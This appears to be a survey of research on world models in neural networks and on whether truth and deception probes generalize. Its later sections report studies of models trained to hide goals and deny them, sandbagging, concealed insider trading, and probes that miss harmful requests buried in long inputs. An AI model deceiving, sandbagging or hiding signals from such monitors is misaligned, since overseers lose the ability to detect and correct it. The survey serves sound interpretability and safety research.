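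That result has held up well. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined the same network and found that it predicted a legal move in 99.94% of positions. A linear probe was 99% accurate at identifying whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. Much of the board is easy to guess from the list of moves, since a disc stays on its square once played and only its colour can change. The paper therefore compared the probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The probe recovered 92% of the difference between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

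Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on 20 million Othello games. Each network's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time. They then ran the inductive bias probe on these networks and, for comparison, on networks of the same designs that had not been trained on any games. The probe used different move orders that can lead to the same position. They also trained both sets of networks on ordinary questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. The table gives three of the five designs. The LSTM is an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running summary, and Mamba-2 is a recent design that works similarly.

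| Network | Trained on games first? | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | no | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer | yes | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| LSTM | no | 0.44 | 0.68 | 79% |
| LSTM | yes | 0.56 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Mamba-2 | no | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2 | yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

Training on games did surprisingly little to improve the probe's scores. The transformer became no better at respecting states, and all five designs became worse at distinguishing them. But the last column shows that the training helped a great deal with a real question about the board, and it also helped with the two other questions.

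These results can be reconciled. A network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar outputs for boards that differ in only a few squares. This is useful for counting discs, but D-IB penalises it because the random labels treat two nearly identical boards as unrelated. The drop in D-IB may therefore partly reflect a better representation of the board. The R-IB results are harder to explain. If a network relies on the board alone, two move orders that lead to the same board should give the same output, but after training on games the five designs scored only 0.56 to 0.70. Across networks, a combination of the two scores also predicted accuracy on the three real questions, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.96, so the probe does measure something useful.

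Vafa and colleagues also looked for what the networks used instead of the board. They suspected that the networks grouped boards by which moves are legal next, since predicting the next move requires only that information. In all five designs, two different boards were more likely to receive the same output if they allowed the same moves. A network fine-tuned to draw the board often put discs of the wrong colour on some squares, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the true one.

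The lattice experiment shows the same tendency in a much smaller world. A walker starts at the left end of a line of up to five positions. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, but it cannot move past either end. Every network learned to predict only legal moves. With few positions, their inductive biases were close to the true states, but the scores fell as the line grew longer. For five positions, the LSTM had an R-IB of 0.78 and a D-IB of 0.92, while the transformer had 0.48 and 0.68.

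The three middle positions all allow the same next moves, and the networks tended to confuse them. A network still needs some information about which position it is in to predict later moves, because two steps left are legal from the third position but not from the second. The LSTM has to carry this information forward in its running summary. A transformer can access the whole list of moves at each step, so it has less need to store the exact position, which may be why transformers scored worst on this task.

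*Othello-GPT* and the networks that Vafa and colleagues studied are different, but the findings about them are compatible. A network can represent the board accurately and use that representation to choose moves, yet still rely partly on other features when it learns a new task from 100 examples. Being able to read a concept from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the concept will carry over to further training.

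### The reply from Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed partly because of how its input data was represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Each word is represented by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so the network starts with no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and has to learn the layout of space from the orbits.

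The network only partly learned to represent the planet's position. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in its word representations that best matched the true coordinate, and the fit had an R² of about 0.86 on both axes. In this internal map, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds that were roughly in order, but the points within each cloud had very little order. A network that doesn't accurately represent a planet's distance from the sun has little chance of learning a force that depends on that distance.

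The problem was that the bins were too fine for the amount of data. In smaller experiments on a point that swings back and forth, Liu and colleagues found that the error in the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. According to this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins improves the map but makes the positions less precise, so the best number is somewhere in between.

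The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which Vafa and colleagues had found worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that the network has to use its own predictions as inputs to predict a long stretch of orbit, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data they tried.

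Even then, when given up to 100 past positions, the network appeared to fit an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler did, rather than compute the force, as Newton did. Linear probes could read the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but they read the force less accurately (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the two most recent positions, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

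Two positions are enough because Newton's laws need only a body's current position and velocity. For a short time step Δt, and a planet of mass 1,

next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + force · Δt².

Suppose a planet circles at distance 1 from a sun whose gravity has strength 1, and the time step Δt is 0.2, as in Liu and colleagues' data. The planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). With no force, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). The gravitational force is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by Δt² gives a shift of −0.04 along the first axis, which puts the planet at (0.980, 0.199). This agrees with the true position to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has too little information to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the gravitational force.

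### Does the reply rescue the optimistic view?

Liu and colleagues showed that one technical choice partly caused the original failure. Their network also needed much less built into it than some earlier ones. A network by Lemos and colleagues, which Vafa and colleagues mention, recovered the law of gravitation, but only after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. The assumptions Liu and colleagues used, smooth space and dependence on the recent past, are much weaker and apply to most of physics.

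But people who already knew the answer chose the window of two positions. The window also suits Liu and colleagues' simplified orbit data, in which every sun pulls equally hard. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not the strength of the sun's pull, so a network would need at least a third position in the original data, where the suns' masses varied tenfold.

The network with the long window also predicted better, which is a bigger problem for the optimistic view. Fitting an ellipse to many past points averages out the noise, whereas calculating from two points carries it into the prediction. A developer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents ellipses. Every orbit in the training data was an ellipse, so training on them could not favour representing forces over representing ellipses, just as training on pictures of cows in meadows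 could not favour shape over grass. Predictions based on forces would differ from those based on ellipses if, for example, a rocket fired its engine or a second star passed nearby.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that a network that represents forces would cope better with such cases. They used linear probes to identify forces and ellipses but did not run the inductive bias probe, so it is unknown whether the short-window network would learn new Newtonian tasks more easily. On the evidence so far, the reply supports the view that the right bias has to be supplied, but it also shows that a fairly general bias can be enough.

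Restricting what a network sees is only one way to help it learn a world model that carries over to new tasks. In Park's experiments with cities, much of the benefit came from training on several tasks, but neither team trained an orbit network on more than one. Developers can also train a network directly to track the state of the system it is modelling. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes networks that learned to solve a Rubik's cube. Networks that were also trained to track the cube's state represented it better than those trained only on solutions, and they solved more cubes after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

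### Agents that succeed with poor predictions

The term "world model" can mean an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the current state, such as the position on a board, or an explicit model of how the state will change. *MetaOthello* (2026) draws this distinction. Some AI agents have a component built to predict such changes. It compresses the agent's observations into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state, so the agent can compare plans before it acts.

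Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, define when such a component is faithful to its environment. Let *s* be the true state, *a* an action and *z* the latent state that the agent computes from its observations. Once the agent has seen enough to start from, two conditions must hold:

- Predicting must agree with observing. If the agent applies its learned dynamics to *z* and *a*, it must get the same latent state as it would by taking the action in the real environment and encoding what it then sees.
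- The latent state must contain the whole true state, so two situations with the same *z* must have the same *s*.

The second condition rules out the trivial solution of encoding every situation as the same list of zeros, which would let an agent always predict its next latent state correctly.

To test the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use a score called latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of an episode and let the agent's learned dynamics predict *H* steps ahead from the actions alone. They then compare the predicted latent state with the one the agent computes from what actually happened:

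LRC(H) = R²( latent state from the real observations at step H, predicted latent state at step H ).

A faithful model scores 100% at every *H*. For the second condition, they train nonlinear probes to read physical quantities such as angles and speeds from the latent state.

The experiments covered three families of agent. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing observations, and LeWM learns only to predict its own latent states, with a separate planner added afterwards. The three tasks were deliberately simple. In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright. In CartPole, it swings the pole upright by moving the cart the pole is attached to, and in Reacher, it moves a two-jointed arm to a target. Each agent learned from either the true physical state or images.

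Agents that earned high reward often predicted poorly, especially those that learned from images. The clearest comparisons come from CartPole, where the researchers also gave some image-based agents the true velocities, because a single image does not show them.

| Agent and input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
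| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 80% | 5% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 100% | 100% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and true velocities | 99% | 94% | 195 |

Both versions of TD-MPC2 solved the task about equally well, although one of them could barely predict what would happen 30 steps later (less than a second of simulated time). LeWM's predictions remained good for 30 steps, but swinging the pole up takes longer than that, and LeWM's reward was low.

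TD-MPC2 also has components that estimate how valuable a situation is and which action to take. To test whether these make up for poor dynamics, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed them and planned with the learned dynamics alone. Agents with a high LRC did as well as before, but the image-based Pendulum and CartPole agents, whose LRC was near zero, did much worse. In a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 tasks from true states, reward and LRC were uncorrelated across tasks.

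These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues about general agents, since most of these agents had only one goal each and the theorem doesn't specify where in an agent the model is. But the results show that a developer cannot infer from an agent's success that the component labelled "world model" is accurate. An agent that gets its reward from learned habits is also likely to do badly if given a new goal in the same environment, because the habits would no longer fit, while an accurate model of the dynamics would still apply.

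Probes could read positions from the latent states of image-based agents almost as well as from those of agents that saw the true state, but they read velocities much less accurately. Adding true velocities helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM predict, though not DreamerV3, and did not close the gap. In another experiment, the researchers passed the true state through layers that scrambled it without losing information. LeWM could solve CartPole with one such layer but not with two. As with the orbit network's bins, the form of the information made a large difference.

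A low LRC can come from a small error at the start rather than from a wrong model of how the world works. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this by building an artificial agent with perfect dynamics and a slightly inaccurate encoder. Its LRC collapsed because the initial error grew with each step, but its reward could stay high. They also checked their main results on predictions converted back into physical units, and on episodes generated by the agents instead of random ones. Image-based agents looked somewhat less bad in physical units, but the conclusion was the same. They present the results as counterexamples to the idea that successful control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all such agents fail in this way.

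### What is known about large models

The orbit, Othello, lattice and control experiments all used networks trained for one narrow purpose, which makes the results easy to interpret because the researchers know the true state and everything in the training data. A large language model is trained on thousands of explanations of Newton's laws, so whether it has the right concepts is less in question than whether it uses them when nothing in the input mentions them.

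Vafa and colleagues included a small test of this kind on three leading models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so they put the data in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the orbit but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law. The test is weak evidence about the models' understanding of physics, because it covered only five solar systems and the models had to guess what the numbers meant.

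*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026), a more careful study, tested whether language models can use a map they have only just learned. The researchers placed unrelated words on a hidden grid or line and showed the models a long series of these words, in which consecutive words were usually neighbours on the map. In four models with public weights, including Google's Gemma 3, the activations gradually came to mirror the map. The models then saw examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two squares further down", and had to apply it to a new word.

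They mostly failed. Their best accuracy was about 40%, on the smaller grid, although some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. They could therefore learn the rule, and their activations contained the map, but they could not reliably use the map to apply the rule. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. This closely resembles the Othello result, but in far larger models trained on far more varied data. GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which reason in writing before they answer, did much better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models had almost no trouble once they were given the coordinates.

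In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or a force that changes over time. Eleven language models could place particles, watch them move, and submit a law and an explanation. The best models passed about half of the worlds, and they consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, and it gained less from more experiments. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it fitted the data without revising its idea of how the world worked. The same gap between prediction and explanation separates Kepler from Newton, but this model had both of their accounts in its training data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) similarly found that models reproduce known laws from memory but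 struggle to discover new structure.

Wiemann and colleagues gave models a hint that the physics might be unusual. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models without this hint, in a simulated room with balls and boxes where one law was different. In one version, two balls that came close together both rose into the air. The models had no assigned task and could act freely. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, and no other model did so in any attempt.

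The gap between the models is smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 stated the correct law in 16.7% of its attempts, compared with 19.0% for GPT-6 Astra, but none of Claude's reports met the standard of evidence. Much of the difficulty was also in deciding to investigate. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 did not help, because it usually stopped after about 40. Another model saw a ball start moving for no apparent reason but continued with its planned experiment.

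## Whether a failed concept detector means the model lacks the concept

A linear probe could read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT's activations, but probes recovered velocities only poorly from agents that had learned from images. A poor result like this may mean that the network lacks the concept, or that the probe failed to detect it. The difference matters most for truth and deception, because developers want probes for these concepts to work on statements and lies unlike those the probes were trained on.

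### Truth probes on altered statements

Early truth probes proved less general than they seemed when researchers tested them on other data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its accuracy fell from 82% on that set to 54% on eight others, where guessing would score 50%. Training on more than 40 datasets raised accuracy on new kinds of task to about 70%.

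A probe that fails in this way might be using the wrong direction, even though the activations still separate true from false. Suppose activations consist of two numbers. Ordinary true statements give (1, 0) and false ones (−1, 0), but in an unusual word order, true statements give (0, 1) and false ones (0, −1). A probe trained on ordinary statements uses only the first number, so it scores every reordered statement 0. A probe trained on reordered statements uses the second number and classifies them all correctly. If every reordered statement instead gave (0, 0), no probe could separate the true ones from the false ones.

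To find out which of these happens, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained their probes on each altered version of the statements. They added typos or stray punctuation, negated the statements, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or machine-translated them into French and Spanish. All of these changes except negation, which reverses the correct label, were supposed to preserve the meaning. The study covered ten models, four sets of questions or statements, and more than 2,000 probes.

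Haller and colleagues used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each version was to a model. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log P(token i, given the tokens before it) ).

If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each had a probability of 1/4. A typo that cuts the last probability to 1/512 raises the perplexity to 16.

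Perplexity is only an indirect measure of rarity in the training data, but the two are related. The training data of one model, OLMo, is public, so the researchers could count how often sequences of six tokens from the test statements appeared in it. Versions with rarer sequences tended to have higher perplexity (a correlation of −0.69).

For each model and method, they fitted a line to AUC against perplexity. A steeper negative slope means AUC fell faster as the statements became less familiar. The table gives some of these slopes for two Llama models from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and a small Gemma model from Google. "Asking" means the model saw six worked examples before judging whether a statement was correct.

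| Model and method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 8B, nonlinear probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 8B, asking | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 70B, nonlinear probe | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 70B, asking | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |
| Gemma 4B, nonlinear probe | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

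For Llama 8B, all three methods started with an AUC of at least 0.96 on True-False, a set of simple factual statements, and got worse as perplexity rose. Restricting MMLU to the questions the model had answered correctly raised the AUCs but did not make them decline more slowly as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to the training data.

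Negation was an exception and harmed neither kind of probe. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Retrained probes succeed on negated statements, so the earlier failures probably came from the probes.

The effect of model size is less clear than the steep slopes for Llama 70B suggest. When asked directly, the 70B model was steadier than the 8B one on three of the four sets, so it could apparently still judge many statements that the probe could no longer classify. The probe used only the activations at the statement's last token, in a layer the researchers had chosen using the unaltered versions. The 70B model may hold the information in another layer, or it may work out whether an altered statement is true only when a question requires it.

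The slopes are also hard to compare across models and topics, because the same typos tend to multiply perplexity instead of adding a fixed amount. Suppose typos double the perplexity of two texts, one starting at 5 and the other at 20, and lower the AUC by 0.1 for both. The first slope is then four times as steep. Haller and colleagues describe their slopes as standardised, but slopes standardised separately for each case could not fall below −1, and some of theirs do, so this problem probably remains. It may explain why professional medicine, with a starting perplexity of 5, looks much more brittle (a slope of −2.25) than moral disputes, which starts at 21 (a slope of −0.44). The researchers took this sort of pattern as a sign that wider coverage in the training data does little for robustness.

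A flat slope can also mislead. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama model out of their comparison of sizes because its probe started at an AUC of 0.59, close to the chance level of 0.5, and had little room to fall.

### Did the changes remove the answer?

A retrained probe can also fail because the altered text no longer contains the information needed to predict the label. For example, one wrong digit can turn a true statement about 1914 into a false one about 1944. The statement keeps its "true" label, so a perfect truth probe would be marked wrong for classifying it as false. A poor translation can similarly change the name of an animal so that the text no longer matches its label.

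Results on a related test suggest that typos preserve most of the information. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added single-character typos to MMLU questions, where guessing scores 25%. With typos in three-quarters of the words, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini still answered 69% correctly, compared with 82% on clean questions. Llama 8B was more fragile, with accuracy dropping from 67% to 51% when only 5% of the words had typos.

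GPT-4o mini lost about seven points when 5% of the words had typos, but only another six when the share rose to 75%. If typos mainly destroyed information, the loss should have grown more steadily. It seems more likely that a few typos were enough to disrupt how the model processed questions it could otherwise answer.

Suresh and colleagues suggest a mechanism for this. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into many candidate concepts, only a few of which should be active at once. When they put a typo in every word of the input to a small model trained on children's stories without typos, the number of active concepts rose by nearly 30%. Irrelevant concepts in the activations might make truth harder to detect, though the experiment did not test this directly. The extra concepts could also be errors the autoencoder makes on unfamiliar activations.

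Loss of information is therefore unlikely to explain a complete collapse, but it could explain part of a gradual decline. The effect of translation is harder to assess. Translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity, presumably because the models were trained on a lot of French and Spanish. Perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, so a model can have low perplexity on French text without having learned a particular fact in French. Errors by the translation program would also lower the AUC without raising perplexity.

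Detectors do better on undamaged questions about new subjects. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small detector to predict from the activations of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B whether the model's answer to a question would be right. They trained it on one set of questions and tested it on others, and some tests switched between open questions and multiple choice. Most AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector used only activations from before the answer, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it could also use activations from the answer.

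This detector picks up the model's uncertainty, whereas a truth probe judges a given statement. It would therefore miss a falsehood that the model learned from its training data and states confidently, as Bhatnagar and colleagues acknowledge. When used before the answer begins, it may also partly measure how obscure the question is, since obscure questions are difficult in every dataset. The result is still good evidence that some signal of what a model knows carries over to new subjects. It is compatible with the brittleness that Haller and colleagues found, because they changed the wording but not the subject.

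### A deception probe that used the wrong components

The evidence on deception more often suggests that the probe is at fault than that the model lacks the concept. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama 8B's activations for honest and deceptive responses in role-play scenarios, then tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, a model may conceal insider trading, in one case in a report and in the other when asked to confirm what happened. The third involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

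The probe's AUC was 0.874 on the confirmations, 0.706 on the reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. But when the researchers trained probes on the new datasets, the AUCs were between 0.869 and 0.950, even though these probes could use only the first 100 principal components of the role-play activations (the directions along which those activations vary most). Those components contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in every dataset.

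Yoo and Skapars then searched for a probe whose weights came from role-play data but that still worked on other datasets. The search started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved the result on labelled examples from the new dataset. It stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. On examples held out from the search, the AUC rose to about 0.93 for the reports and 0.83 for sandbagging.

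The original probe had far more information but did worse, because some of the features that separated the two classes in role-play did not separate them elsewhere. The small cow network from earlier has the same problem. Without its background input, its remaining weight on shape gives the right answer on the beach.

The search needs labels from the new dataset, so it shows what is possible but is not a ready-made method. Ranking the components by how heavily the role-play probe relied on them did not help. The researchers also tried an approach that needs no new labels, in which a language model described each component from the examples at its two extremes and rated how well the contrast would generalize. A probe restricted to the 19 highest-rated components reached 0.881 on the reports, but only 0.662 on sandbagging.

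The overlap between the selected components is only weak evidence that the model has a single concept of deception that the probe missed. Five components were selected for more than one dataset. The searches on the full datasets selected 13, 7 and 14 components out of 100, and if sets of those sizes were chosen at random, three or four components would appear in more than one set on average. Each search may have found something specific to its dataset.

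### One concept of deception or several

If "deception" covers several concepts inside a model, a probe that accurately detects one of them will still fail on the others. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers trained each probe on the same short factual sentences, preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. They ignored the last five tokens so that the probe could not simply learn whether the sentence turned out to be false.

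Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of more realistic behaviour.

| Probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
| --- | --- |
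| General instruction to be honest or deceptive | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, selected on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last row overstates performance, because the researchers selected the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. To check this, they split each dataset in half and found that the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a new dataset for each type of deception, and the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of the 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance.

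Some of the differences between probes have a plausible explanation. In one example, a model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to favour protecting the company over telling the truth. The general probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because the truth went against the role, while a probe trained on outright lies classified it correctly. On the set of answers about well-known facts given under this kind of pressure, the general probe's AUC was 0.374. An AUC well below 0.5 shows that the probe's scores were related to the labels, but in the wrong direction.

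Some evidence also suggests that the types share a common component. Probes for six of them, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave strongly correlated scores, and many probes did well on several of the generated datasets. Natarajan and colleagues accept that their probes partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent. Most plausibly, the model represents a few overlapping kinds of deception, which would also fit the small overlap that Yoo and Skapars found.

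None of these probes performed nearly as well as probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Those near-perfect scores don't prove that the model has a concept of deception either, because honest and deceptive answers within a dataset often differ in length, tone or subject, and a probe trained on that dataset can use any such difference.

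Training probes on more varied data can make them work where earlier probes failed. Earlier in 2026, another team had fine-tuned models to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and found probes ineffective on them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contained a falsehood that the model should recognise as false. They tested the probes on seven of the earlier models and one of their own. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials of the model's real goal from honest denials of other goals, with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997.

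Most of these models did represent their denials as false, despite the earlier failure to detect it. The probes did badly on one model, which had learned to underperform in mathematics (an AUC of 0.63), but the AUC rose to 0.93 after an example of the hidden behaviour appeared in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without the example, the model may not have "believed" that it had the goal. If so, its denials were wrongly labelled as lies.

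### A shared direction with local corrections

A direction can fail to carry over to new contexts because it includes features that merely accompany the concept, or because the network represents the concept differently in different contexts. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method that addresses both problems. It requires training examples from several known contexts, called environments, such as direct requests and requests framed as role-play.

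The method, CARE, learns one direction that all environments share and a residual for each environment, which is a correction at right angles to the shared direction. For activations *h* from environment *z*, the score is

score = w₀ · h + r_z · h + b,

where w₀ is the shared direction, r_z is the residual and b is a constant.

Suppose again that activations consist of two numbers. Harmful direct requests give (1, 1) and harmless ones give (−1, −1), while harmful role-play requests give (1, −1) and harmless ones give (−1, 1). A probe trained only on direct requests might learn the direction (1, 1), which scores every role-play request 0. CARE would learn the shared direction (1, 0) and the residuals (0, 1) for direct requests and (0, −1) for role-play. The shared direction alone scores every harmful request 1 and every harmless one −1. Adding the residual that matches the request type doubles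 these scores to 2 and −2, while adding the other residual makes every score 0.

Training minimises a sum of up to three terms:

loss = λ₁ · (errors of the full score) + λ₂ · (errors of the residual alone) + λ₃ · (unevenness of the shared direction across environments).

The first term matters most. The second keeps the residuals from becoming useless, and the third discourages a shared direction that does well in one environment at the expense of another. The researchers chose the terms' weights, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, using held-out training data, and in many cases the second or third weight came out as zero.

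Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on a language-model version of the cows-on-grass problem. In one task, the probe classified the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. In training, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple phrases and 95% of plural ones in phrases with a relative clause, such as "the grandfathers that the father visits". The tests kept, removed or reversed this link. A second task, telling harmful requests from harmless ones, used the same design, with direct and disguised requests in place of the two phrase types. The table shows accuracy for one model on each task.

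| Task and method | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singular or plural, ordinary linear probe | 92.9% | 50.5% | 7.2% |
| Singular or plural, CARE shared direction | 99.0% | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Singular or plural, CARE with residual | 93.3% | 50.0% | 6.1% |
| Harmful or harmless, ordinary linear probe | 94.5% | 70.8% | 46.5% |
| Harmful or harmless, CARE shared direction | 91.0% | 86.8% | 81.5% |
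| Harmful or harmless, CARE with residual | 96.7% | 70.4% | 43.4% |

The ordinary probe for number was almost always wrong when the link between number and phrase type was reversed, so it had learned phrase type instead. The shared direction was right about four times in five, so the activations contained a usable distinction between singular and plural, which the ordinary probe had not learned from its training examples.

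Adding the residual brought the spurious link back in these two models, although it improved accuracy in some others. Across all models, tasks and tests, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method in 28 of 30 comparisons. But CARE did not always solve the problem. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction identified harmful requests with only 44.5% accuracy when the link was reversed, worse than guessing.

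The shared direction also worked on new data. It was the most accurate method in 11 of 15 tests on toxic statements about groups that did not appear in training. On a separate set of harmful and harmless requests, it was 79.7% accurate, compared with 66.5% for the best alternative. In the main tests, both environments had appeared in training, so these two results are better evidence about unfamiliar cases, although the models were small.

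Researchers also use concept directions for steering, changing the activations along a direction to change the model's behaviour. Karlekar and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of the model's expected continuation to that of the opposite one after steering. A ratio below 1 means steering reversed the model's preference. CARE had the lowest ratio in 19 of the 30 comparisons, usually with the residual included.

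In the other 11, the best method for steering was the simplest one, which subtracts the average activation for one class from the average for the other and uses the difference as the direction. For grammatical number in one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with the link reversed, this direction was only 6% accurate as a probe but steered better than any other, with a ratio of 0.18. A direction can therefore be nearly useless for detecting a concept even when steering with it changes the part of the activations that the model uses for that concept.

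### Long inputs that hid the signal

Large commercial models have similar problems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for harmful help with computer security. They trained most of the probes only on short inputs, because training on long ones was about 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on requests placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

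| Probe | Missed on short inputs | Missed on long inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention, learns which tokens to weight | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% |

Averaging a probe's scores over all tokens can hide a harmful request. Suppose each token of the request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an input if the average is above zero. A request of 50 tokens with 50 ordinary tokens around it averages 1.5. With 500,000 ordinary tokens, the average is about −0.9995, although every token of the request still scores 4.

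Changing how the probe combined the scores helped, even without long training inputs. A version that used the highest-scoring window of ten tokens missed only 3.0% of the long cases, which is strong evidence that the activations still contained the signal. Taking a maximum also makes false positives more likely, because a long input gives many chances for something harmless to score high. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens missed none of the long cases but also flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs.

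No single probe was best on every kind of input, and Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad reliability requires both a suitable probe design and diverse training examples. Variety also mattered for the truth probes trained on more than 40 datasets. It mattered much more than the size of the datasets, and about ten examples from each were enough for good results.

### What a failed probe entitles one to conclude

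When a probe fails on new cases, a researcher can retrain it on labelled examples of those cases and ask the model about them directly. Whether the failure suggests that the model lacks the concept depends on the results of both tests.

| Result on the new cases | Conclusion it supports | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old probe fails and a retrained one succeeds | The activations separate the cases, so the old probe was at fault | Whether the two probes detect the same concept |
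| A restricted or shared direction from the old data succeeds | Old and new cases have a usable feature in common | Whether the new labels guided the choice of direction |
| Both probes fail, but the model judges the cases correctly | The model has the information in some other place or form | Whether the concept is spread out, or arises only when a question needs it |
| Both probes fail, and so does the model | The model may lack the concept here | Whether the inputs still contained the answer and the labels were right |
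| The old probe succeeds | Something it detects carries over | Whether this is the concept or a companion, such as difficulty |

A single retrained probe that works on held-out examples shows that the activations separate the cases. Failed probes cannot prove that the information is absent, but they are stronger evidence of absence if the researcher has tried other layers, tokens and types of probe, and has checked that people or a more capable model can still judge the altered inputs.

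By this standard, Haller and colleagues showed that truth becomes harder to read from one point in the network as the wording becomes more unusual. This is stronger evidence of a weak representation than any failure of an existing probe on new data, but it does not establish that the models no longer represented what was true. For deception, most failures fit the first two rows of the table.

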